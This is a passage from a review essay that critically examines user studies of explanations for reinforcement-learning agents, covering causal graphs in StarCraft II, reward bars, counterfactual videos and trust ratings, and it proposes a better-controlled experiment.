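Causal explanations clearly improved people's predictions over no explanation only in the adversarial task (p = 0.019). In the rescue and collaborative tasks, the p-values were 0.130 and 0.518. Even the adversarial result comes from a test that treats all 120 answers in each condition as independent, although each person gave four of them. The paper also reports a t-test for that task, which gives p = 0.056.

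The benefit in the adversarial task is still probably real, because the gap of 15 percentage points nearly matches the gap in the 120-person study, which used a very similar game. The evidence that the benefit carries over to other tasks is much weaker, since the gap was 9 points in the rescue task and 4 in the collaborative one. The researchers note that common sense may have helped people in the rescue and adversarial tasks. This could explain why people did fairly well in the rescue task without help, but not why causal explanations helped so little in the collaborative task.

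Distal explanations did better than no explanation in all three tasks. They also did better than causal explanations in the collaborative task, by 31 points (p < 0.001), but the differences in the adversarial and rescue tasks were not statistically significant (p = 0.297 and 0.095).

The collaborative task produced the largest effect in either StarCraft II study, but it didn't measure how well people predict the agent. Participants answered "What would you do next?" instead of "What will the agent do next?", and an answer counted as correct if it best supported the agent. Supporting the agent is a useful skill, and perhaps a more practical one than predicting it, but a person could have that skill without knowing how the agent chooses its actions.

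Much of this gap may be due to the content of distal explanations, which include an action the agent takes later. The task is to put up buildings in a certain order, so someone who has read several times which action comes later has learned much of that order. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that next-action tests normally rule out explanations that contain the agent's next action. The distal explanations came before the test and didn't give the answers away, but participants had already read several examples of the kind of answer the test required.

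The ratings followed the same pattern. In the collaborative task, distal explanations got the top rating about twice as often as causal ones on all four scales (for understanding, 42 per cent against 19). The only significant difference in the other tasks was for sufficient detail in the adversarial task, where distal explanations got the top rating 56 per cent of the time and causal ones 40 per cent.

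### Eight experts

*CausalXRL* tested eight experienced players instead of online workers. Each had played real-time strategy games for more than seven years, and they averaged more than 1,000 hours of play. They learned the rules of MicroRTS, passed a quiz, and then predicted what would happen a few steps after a given position.

Each expert answered one set of questions with the local causal graph for the position and a different set with SHAP values, which measure how much each feature contributed. With SHAP, they could also look back at earlier positions. The experts got 8 of 8 predictions right with the graph and 4 of 8 with SHAP.

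The researchers say they did not design the study for statistical comparison. The totals suggest each expert answered one question under each condition. If so, four experts did better with the graph and none did better with SHAP. Even if the two aids were equally good, all four would do better with the same aid one time in eight.

The questions also suited the graph. One of the two example questions in the appendix is which type of blue unit an increase in red's heavy units would affect first. Someone with the graph can look for an arrow from red's heavy units, but a list of SHAP values has no arrows between units. The other example is about blue's plan, and its answer options are short chains, such as building a barracks and then more ranged units, which look like paths through a graph. The experts' answers had to match what happened in the game, so their success is some evidence that the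 graphs were right about these positions, but weaker evidence that the graphs would help with questions in another form.

The experts rated the local graphs 4.63 out of 5 for understanding, 4.50 for satisfaction and 4.38 for sufficient information. The global graph scored 4.50, 4.00 and 3.75 on the same measures. Ratings of trust in the local graphs ranged from 4.00 to 4.75. The paper gives no ratings of the SHAP display, so the graphs' ratings can't be compared with it. One expert understood the two arrows by which blue's ranged and heavy units reduce each other only after the experimenter explained that they represented a trade-off, and a newcomer would probably need more help.

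### Predicting without a causal model

Several groups have tested explanations that involve no causal model of the game. Some did not help people predict agents, but others did, so a causal model is not necessary for an explanation to help.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, studied 124 students who had never taken an AI course. The students watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, each time attacking one of four quarters of the map. The agent kept separate estimates for six types of future reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones, and chose the action with the highest total:

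Q(s, a) = Σ Q꜀(s, a)

where c runs over the six types. *Reward bars* display the six numbers for each action. They are faithful in a way that a graph of the game is not, because the agent really does choose by adding them up. One group of students saw reward bars after each decision, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither.

At the end, the students described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). But they were no better at prediction overall. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation, and no group improved over the session. In three of the 14 decisions, the students with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best.

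Anderson and colleagues think the students with both explanations had too much to take in. In one of those decisions, students without explanations predicted correctly by guessing that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some students with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

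The descriptions showed understanding that the prediction test did not measure. The agent had learned to expect penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking enemies. Eight students noticed this error, and all eight had seen reward bars. The error rarely showed in the agent's choices, so noticing it could improve a student's understanding of the agent without improving their predictions.

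One possible reason for the lack of a difference in prediction is that marking answers right or wrong is too crude. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, therefore rescored the same data with partial credit. One of their measures is the *loss in value*,

LV = V(â) − V(a)

where V is the agent's own estimate of an action's value, â is the action it took and a is the action the person predicted. In the first decision, the agent valued the four options at 31, −28, −284 and −313. Someone who predicted the second-best option loses 59 points, and someone who predicted the worst loses 344. Even with this finer measure, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.87).

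Koujalgi and colleagues also ran a new study with 86 people, who predicted an agent's moves in a four-in-a-row game with 36 squares. Only three people got the second prediction right, while about nine in ten got the fourth right. Researchers cannot use questions that nearly everyone gets right or wrong to tell good explanations from bad ones. The average scores in the StarCraft II studies were mostly well away from both extremes, but some individual questions may still have had this problem.

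Other explanations without a causal model did improve prediction. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree to imitate an agent, then have a language model turn the tests that the tree applies in the current state into a plain explanation. They point out that a decision tree does not explicitly model causality. In their example, an engineer robot moves east in a search-and-rescue task. If the tree checks only for unexplored rooms and not for visible rubble, a reader can learn from the explanation that the robot is exploring and guess that it will leave the rubble for later. People predicted agents' actions more accurately with these explanations, and found them as helpful as ones by a human expert.

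In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues train an extra model for each source of reward, such as a goal or a flight of stairs. It learns how strongly that source affects each action:

U꜀(s, a) = |r꜀| + γ max U꜀(s′, a′)

This resembles the target in Q-learning, but it counts only reward from source c and ignores its sign, so U꜀ measures the strength of an influence, good or bad. When a user asks why a robot went down instead of up, the program simulates both routes and compares the influences along them. The answer might be that the robot would "fear falling down the stairs" if it went up. Participants who read such explanations predicted the agent's choices better than those who read other standard types of explanation. The explanations have no causal graph, but they address why the agent chose one action instead of the other and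 name what it avoids.

The largest gains come from *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026), which explains teams of agents that act separately. Its program records the order in which the agents finish tasks, then finds the shortest set of conditions that distinguishes the moments when a team completes a given task from other moments. For example, it might find that task A must be complete before agents 2 and 4 can do task C, and that task B may also need to be complete. The program derives these conditions only from the order of events, although they sound causal.

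In a study with 21 people, these explanations led to far more correct answers than an older method did on all three types of question. In a separate study with 20 people, summaries of the team's behaviour raised the average from 3.1 to 4.25 correct answers out of six. But the older method explained each agent separately and left out how the agents cooperated, which many of the questions were about, so people did better largely because they had information that the comparison lacked.

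Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal instead of its next action. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Participants saw a position with an explanation and chose among the four goals, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

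| Explanation | Correct goals (%) |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar position during training | 53.0 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9 |
| Statement of its next action | 28.7 |
| Saliency map | 22.5 |

The reward forecast helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because only that agent's predicted rewards were negative. When people saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. More footage of the agent, without stated reasons, was by far the most useful aid.

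### What the StarCraft II comparisons leave out

To test whether causal links help, researchers must compare two explanations that differ only in those links. The relevant-variable explanations in the 120-person study do not provide this comparison because they are partly causal themselves. A sentence stating that an action is likely to increase some variable describes an effect of the action.

The causal explanations also contain much else that the comparison explanations leave out. The causal answer about the supply depot names the agent's goal, contrasts the depot with the barracks, and includes a picture of the path from depots to destroyed units. Any of these could have raised the scores. Someone who reads several times that the goal is to destroy enemy units has learned the agent's purpose, so the result supports purpose explanations about as well as it supports causal ones.

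The 90-person study had no relevant-variable group, so it compared causal explanations only with no explanation and with a longer version of the same explanations. In the MicroRTS study, the two conditions differed in content, layout and whether the experts could look back. The studies of other explanations don't provide the missing comparison, because none of them tested a causal explanation on the same task.

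To build a causal graph, someone has to draw the arrows or accept strong assumptions to learn them from data. If people could predict the agent just as well from the current numbers and the agent's goal, designers could leave the graph out.

### An experiment that would isolate causal links

A better experiment would give every group the same facts and the same goal, in texts of about the same length, and vary only the links between the facts. For the supply depot, each group could read a different ending after the same opening: "The agent has 1 depot and 22 soldiers. Its goal is to destroy enemy units."

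| Group | Ending |
|---|---|
| Facts only | The agent also has 12 workers and 2 barracks. |
| Correlational | Games with more depots also tend to have more soldiers and more destroyed units. |
| Causal | More depots allow more soldiers, and more soldiers destroy more units. |
| False causal | More soldiers allow more depots, and more depots destroy more units. |

The false version controls for the possibility that causal language helps simply by making people think harder about the game. If it worked as well as the true version, the benefit would come from the explanation's form, not its content. Another group should spend the same amount of time watching extra footage, given how well footage did in Ms. Pac-Man.

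The test would also need situations in which causes and correlations lead to different predictions, because in ordinary play correlations are usually enough to predict what the agent will do. For example, the researchers could destroy three depots while leaving the army intact, then ask participants what the agent will do.

Gyevnar and Towers describe another suitable question, in which people choose which change to a situation would make the agent act differently. In their example, a soldier moves north to protect a villager from a skeleton, and the right answer is to move the villager three tiles closer, which leaves the soldier time to attack another skeleton. Researchers can check these answers in a simulator. The test must use changes that don't appear in the explanations, or people could repeat what they had read.

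The experiment so far would show whether causal links in the game help people predict one agent. To test whether the explanation also has to describe the agent, researchers could add the two depot builders, one that responds to a shortage of depots and one that builds every 60 seconds. Some participants would read how depots affect the game, and others would read what their agent responds to. After the three depots burn down, the explanation of the game should help people predict the agent that responds to shortages but mislead them about the one that builds every 60 seconds, while an explanation of the agent should help them predict either one.

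The groups would have to be larger than before. The intervals in the 120-person study imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. With 30 people per group, a study has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Causal links alone probably have a smaller effect than a whole explanation, and a study would need about 120 people per group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 1 point (half a prediction in eight). Five groups of that size would cost about $5,100 at the $8.50 per participant that Madumal and colleagues paid.

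## Whether people like and trust explanations, and what that shows

In the 120-person StarCraft II study, people rated the explanations after each training clip, before they had to predict anything. Their ratings therefore record how well they thought they understood, which people often misjudge before they have tried to use what they learned.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday objects such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. People saw examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated their own understanding of 48 items on a seven-point scale. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step causal account of how the item works, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism,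 and read an expert's explanation.

People rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One proposed reason is that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that ordinary English blurs the two, since someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to operate it. Similarly, a spectator who reads that supply depots make larger armies possible learns what depots do, but could mistake this for knowing how the agent decides to build them.

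People's ratings of their own understanding seem to depend partly on how knowledgeable they feel in general at that moment, so a lower rating after trying to explain something may not mean that they have found a particular gap in their knowledge. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one, and then rated all six again. The ratings also fell for the devices they hadn't explained. Later experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing, and trying to explain one thing still made people report knowing less about others.

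The illusion also affects explanations of AI systems. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes research in which people consistently rated their own understanding lower when they had to apply it. It also describes the opposite mismatch, in which explanations of a transparent model improved people's tested understanding without significantly changing how well they felt they understood.

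People may feel they understand better after one explanation than after another, even if it helped them no more. This is a more serious problem than everybody overrating their understanding by the same amount, because researchers could then still use ratings to compare explanations.

### Two wordings of the same explanation

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) showed 177 people 16 decisions by an app that judged whether somebody was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some people read causal explanations (Zoe was under the limit "because she drank few units of alcohol"), and others read counterfactual ones (Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more). Everybody rated how helpful each explanation was, then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases.

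Half the participants saw an unfamiliar version of the task, in which the app judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The researchers kept the numbers and the logic of the alcohol cases and changed only the labels, so units of alcohol became pH, for example.

People rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful than the causal ones in both versions (p < 0.001), but didn't predict any better with them (p = 0.71). With both kinds, they correctly predicted about 66 per cent of the alcohol decisions and 56 per cent of the chemical ones, where guessing would get 50 per cent. They were also equally confident in their predictions whichever kind they saw.

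This experiment had no group that read no explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation helped. It also did not find that counterfactual explanations improved prediction. Gyevnar and colleagues mistakenly describe it as having a third group that read no explanation, and cite it while arguing that counterfactual explanations improve prediction. The better results for alcohol are probably due in large part to what people already knew about drinking.

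People rated explanations as more helpful in the alcohol version, where they also predicted better, so the ratings were somewhat informative. But the ratings did not show which wording led to better predictions.

In a second experiment, 173 people read the same explanations, then imagined that the new cases were about themselves and decided whether they would be prepared to drive or to handle the chemical. This time, people who had read counterfactual explanations agreed with the app more often. Celar and Byrne take this as some reassurance that the explanations people prefer can also help them.

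However, counterfactual explanations worked better when the app had judged the person or chemical safe, and causal ones worked better when it had not. In each case, the better explanation was the one that mentioned the bad outcome, such as being over the limit, so people may pay more attention when an explanation mentions danger. Agreeing with the app about whether to drive is also a different skill from predicting what it will decide.

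### The opposite preference for self-driving cars

In the driving study, people preferred explanations that gave purposes or prior causes over counterfactual ones. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that this is because a self-driving car is complicated enough for people to treat it as an agent with goals, and the usual kind of counterfactual explanation leaves those goals out.

This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the mechanistic prompt did as well as the purpose prompt. The two studies also differed in much more than system complexity. Celar and Byrne wrote matched explanations that differed mainly in wording, whereas the prompts in the driving study asked for different things.

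People can also dislike counterfactual explanations of systems that don't seem much like agents. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found counterfactual explanations of a machine-learning model harder to understand than charts of which inputs mattered or pictures of where the model's decision changed. They also thought the counterfactual explanations gave too little detail. A fair test of the agent idea would use the same explanations for a simple system and a complicated one.

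The same study gives another reason to be wary of ratings. People understood the stated information well in the explanations they found easiest, but did badly on questions about what those explanations left out. For example, a spectator might find a short answer about supply depots clear and then fill in the rest incorrectly.

### Videos of the road not taken

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) shows the clearest gap between preference and performance. The researchers used a form of Q-learning to train three agents to drive on a simulated highway. The agents earned rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, weighted differently for each agent. One got 8 points for speed, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right.

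Their method, COViz, shows what would have followed from another action. It works as follows:

1. At each moment in a simulated drive, the program finds the agent's second-best action.
2. It makes the agent take that action, then lets the agent drive as usual for several more steps.
3. It returns to the original moment and continues the drive with the action the agent actually chose.
4. It plays the two futures together in a video, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have gone.

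The program can't show every moment, so it picks those where the choice mattered most. It measures the importance of a moment as

| V(end of actual path) − V(end of alternative path) |

where V is the agent's own estimate of future reward. Amitai and colleagues showed people four such moments for each agent.

One group saw these videos, another saw reward bars, and a third saw both. A fourth group saw only clips of the agent driving. People then said which of two things the agent prioritized, such as speed or changing lanes. The table gives the results for the 115 people in the main study, with satisfaction rated from 1 to 7.

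| What people saw | Correct answers (%) | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31 | 5.40 |
| Videos of the alternative | 42 | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 45 | 5.06 |
| Videos and bars together | 64 | 5.29 |

People who saw both explanations did significantly better than every other group, but satisfaction did not differ significantly between groups. The group that did worst was, if anything, the most satisfied. Researchers who relied only on a satisfaction questionnaire would have had no reason to prefer showing both explanations to showing plain clips.

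(The scores are odd in one respect. Someone choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing, so three groups seem to have done worse than chance. Amitai and colleagues nevertheless describe the videos and the bars as better than guessing, which would make sense only if people had more than two answers to choose from.)

In a second study, 49 people used all three kinds of explanation (the videos, the bars and the combination) and ranked them. 57 per cent ranked the videos first, and 53 per cent ranked the combination last. Yet people got 63 per cent of answers right with the combination, 48 per cent with the bars and 40 per cent with the videos. They always saw the combination last, so practice may have raised their scores with it. But practice can't explain the similar result in the first study, where each person saw only one kind of explanation.

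The combination's low ranking is understandable, since it takes more effort, and one person called it "too confusing for me". That effort matters to anyone who has to use an explanation every day. But the explanation people ranked highest taught them the least, so designers who used these rankings to find the most instructive one would have chosen wrongly.

### Trust in a pancake robot and a drone

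Trust ratings are also a problem because explaining a system can lower people's confidence in it even when it has done nothing wrong. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested explanations of a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that helps with search and rescue. Both are belief-desire-intention agents, which don't learn from rewards. Instead, programmers write out their goals and the possible ways of achieving them. The study therefore examines how people react to explanations without the difficulty of finding out what a trained agent is pursuing.

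A full explanation of such an agent lists the goals, beliefs and preferences behind an action. A contrastive explanation keeps only those that explain why the agent did not do something else. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts. If somebody asks why the agent didn't fetch a colleague's card instead, the contrastive explanation has only two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. In a computer test on 1,000 random sets of goals, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once full explanations had more than ten parts.

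In the study with people, each participant read six scenarios with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. When the robot mixed the ingredients by hand, the full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. The contrastive explanation mentioned only the missing mixer.

Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people. Those who read contrastive explanations trusted both the robot and the drone more than those who read full explanations. The median trust ratings for the robot and the drone were 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5 with contrastive explanations, and 3.33 and 3.5 with no explanation. With full explanations the medians were 3.0 and 3.17, though the paper is inconsistent about which median is for which system. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation.

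Participants also said whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read full explanations were significantly less likely to say it had than people who had read no explanation. In these scenarios, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and the drone headed for a charging station because its battery was low.

Winikoff suggests that the full explanations were too long or too complex. That may be right, but the drone's explanation had another fault. The scenario began with the drone accepting a request to guide a rescuer, yet its explanation ended with the statement that it had received no new requests. A careful reader might have wondered whether the drone had forgotten the rescuer. If that is why confidence dropped, people were paying attention to the explanation.

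When Winikoff showed people both kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the full ones in these two scenarios, preferred the contrastive ones in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. Winikoff thinks people may dislike a contrastive explanation if it assumes the wrong foil. For example, people may not have wondered why the robot didn't toss the pancake in the air, but the contrastive explanation about the spatula answered that question and so left out that the pancake was ready to turn.

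The study also suggests that trust ratings reflect the person as well as the system. People who trusted technology in general gave higher ratings to both the robot (a correlation of 0.52) and the drone (0.38). About a fifth of those who passed the attention checks gave such different answers to two measures of trust in the same system that Winikoff excluded them. Participants never had to predict what either system would do, so the study can't show whether the contrastive explanations helped them understand the systems or only reassured them.

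### When a causal diagram makes decisions worse

Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) found in *How causal information affects decisions* that a correct causal diagram sometimes harms people's decisions, which is unexpected if people think in causes. They asked 1,718 people which of four options a new student should choose to avoid putting on weight. The best answer was to maintain a healthy diet. Some people saw only the question, some also read a short text about the causes of weight gain, and some saw the same causes in a diagram.

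Later experiments used questions about managing diabetes and reducing the risk in retirement savings. The table gives the percentage of people who chose the best answer.

| Decision | No causal information | With causal information |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding weight gain | 88.8 | 80.1 (diagram), 82.7 (text) |
| Managing diabetes, people without personal experience of it | 69.9 | 86.6 (diagram) |
| Reducing risk in savings | 70.3 | 58.0 (diagram or text) |

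Zheng and colleagues think causal information helps newcomers but conflicts with the beliefs of people who already know something about the subject. People with diabetes seemed to do worse with a diagram, but the main diabetes experiment included only 23 of them, and the difference was not significant. On the savings question, people did worse with causal information whether or not they had experience of retirement planning. So prior beliefs are a reasonable but unconfirmed explanation.

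The wrong answers suggest another possibility, which is that a diagram showing several true causes draws attention away from the one that matters most. The diagram about weight included exercise and an indirect social cause. The share of people who recommended a walk every weekend rose from 9.1 to 14.5 per cent, and the share who recommended avoiding friends rose from 0.9 to 4.4 per cent. Both answers mention something in the diagram, but neither is the best advice.

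People had little trouble reading the diagrams. When Zheng and colleagues asked about invented systems, such as a conveyor belt with coloured switches, people chose correctly 81.0 per cent of the time with a diagram and 79.2 per cent with text. People can therefore reason with information in causal form, but that doesn't mean they will decide better when given a causal model of something they already have views about.

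This limits what the psychological research can show about explanations of agents. *Less is more* observes that earlier work on causal reasoning mostly used relationships that were new to participants, which is where diagrams seem to work best. People compare a diagram of something familiar with what they already know, and in *Causal information changes how we reason*, they often called such diagrams oversimplified.

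Most of the 120 participants in the StarCraft II study had little experience with the game, so a causal graph was likely to help them. It might help experienced players less, or even make them do worse.

Asking people whether the diagram had helped would not have revealed the problem. In the weight experiment, people who said it helped chose the best answer 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 86.5 per cent for those who said it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Confidence was more informative, because it changed in the same direction as accuracy. When the experiment was repeated, a diagram lowered the share of people who were very confident about weight from 82.6 to 69.5 per cent. Among people without experience of diabetes, it raised the share who were very confident about that topic from 41.7 to 68.8 per cent.

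### Whether people trust a faulty agent less

One response to these problems is to evaluate explanations without human ratings. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of tests for explanations of reinforcement-learning agents, measures fidelity and stability by computer, on the grounds that people may rate an explanation highly because it is persuasive. Fidelity is worth measuring because no questionnaire can establish whether an explanation is true. But even a perfectly faithful explanation can be unusable, as a complete printout of a network's calculations would be.

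Gyevnar and Towers instead recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation, such as finding a fault in an agent or working alongside it, and using ratings as a supplement. This seems the better approach, as long as people give ratings both before and after the test. A drop in ratings after the test would show that the explanation had made people overconfident.

Trust needs a different test, in which people see both a sound agent and a faulty one. The useful quantity is the difference

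D = trust in the sound agent − trust in the faulty agent

Suppose that without explanations people rate the sound agent 3.4 out of 5 and the faulty one 3.2, so D is 0.2. An explanation that raises the ratings to 4.2 and 4.0 makes people more trusting but no better at telling the agents apart, because D is still 0.2. Researchers who tested only the sound agent would count that explanation as a success. An explanation that changes the ratings to 3.6 and 2.1 raises D to 1.5, which is much more useful.

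The two depot builders would make a good test, because the action influence model gives the same explanation for both. An explanation that mentioned the clock would help people tell them apart. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) cites a warning by Jacovi and Goldberg that explanations that are plausible but not faithful can lead people to misunderstand a system and trust it without good reason.

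Even a faithful explanation helps only if people can recognise a bad reason. Celar and Byrne tested this by reversing every decision their apps made, along with the explanations. For example, the alcohol app might say that somebody was over the limit because they had drunk few units. People rated these explanations as less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, where they could not tell that anything was wrong. A newcomer to StarCraft II may also be unable to spot bad reasons, and would need to learn something about the game before their trust rating could mean much.

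People can also recognise that a system is faulty and still fail to predict its decisions. When 184 people predicted the reversed apps' decisions in new cases, they were right 52 per cent of the time for chemicals but 42 per cent for alcohol, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have predicted what a sensible app would decide, even though they had just seen 16 decisions by an app that was always wrong. They were also more confident about alcohol than about chemicals. A study of a faulty agent should therefore ask people both how much they trust it and what they expect it to do next.
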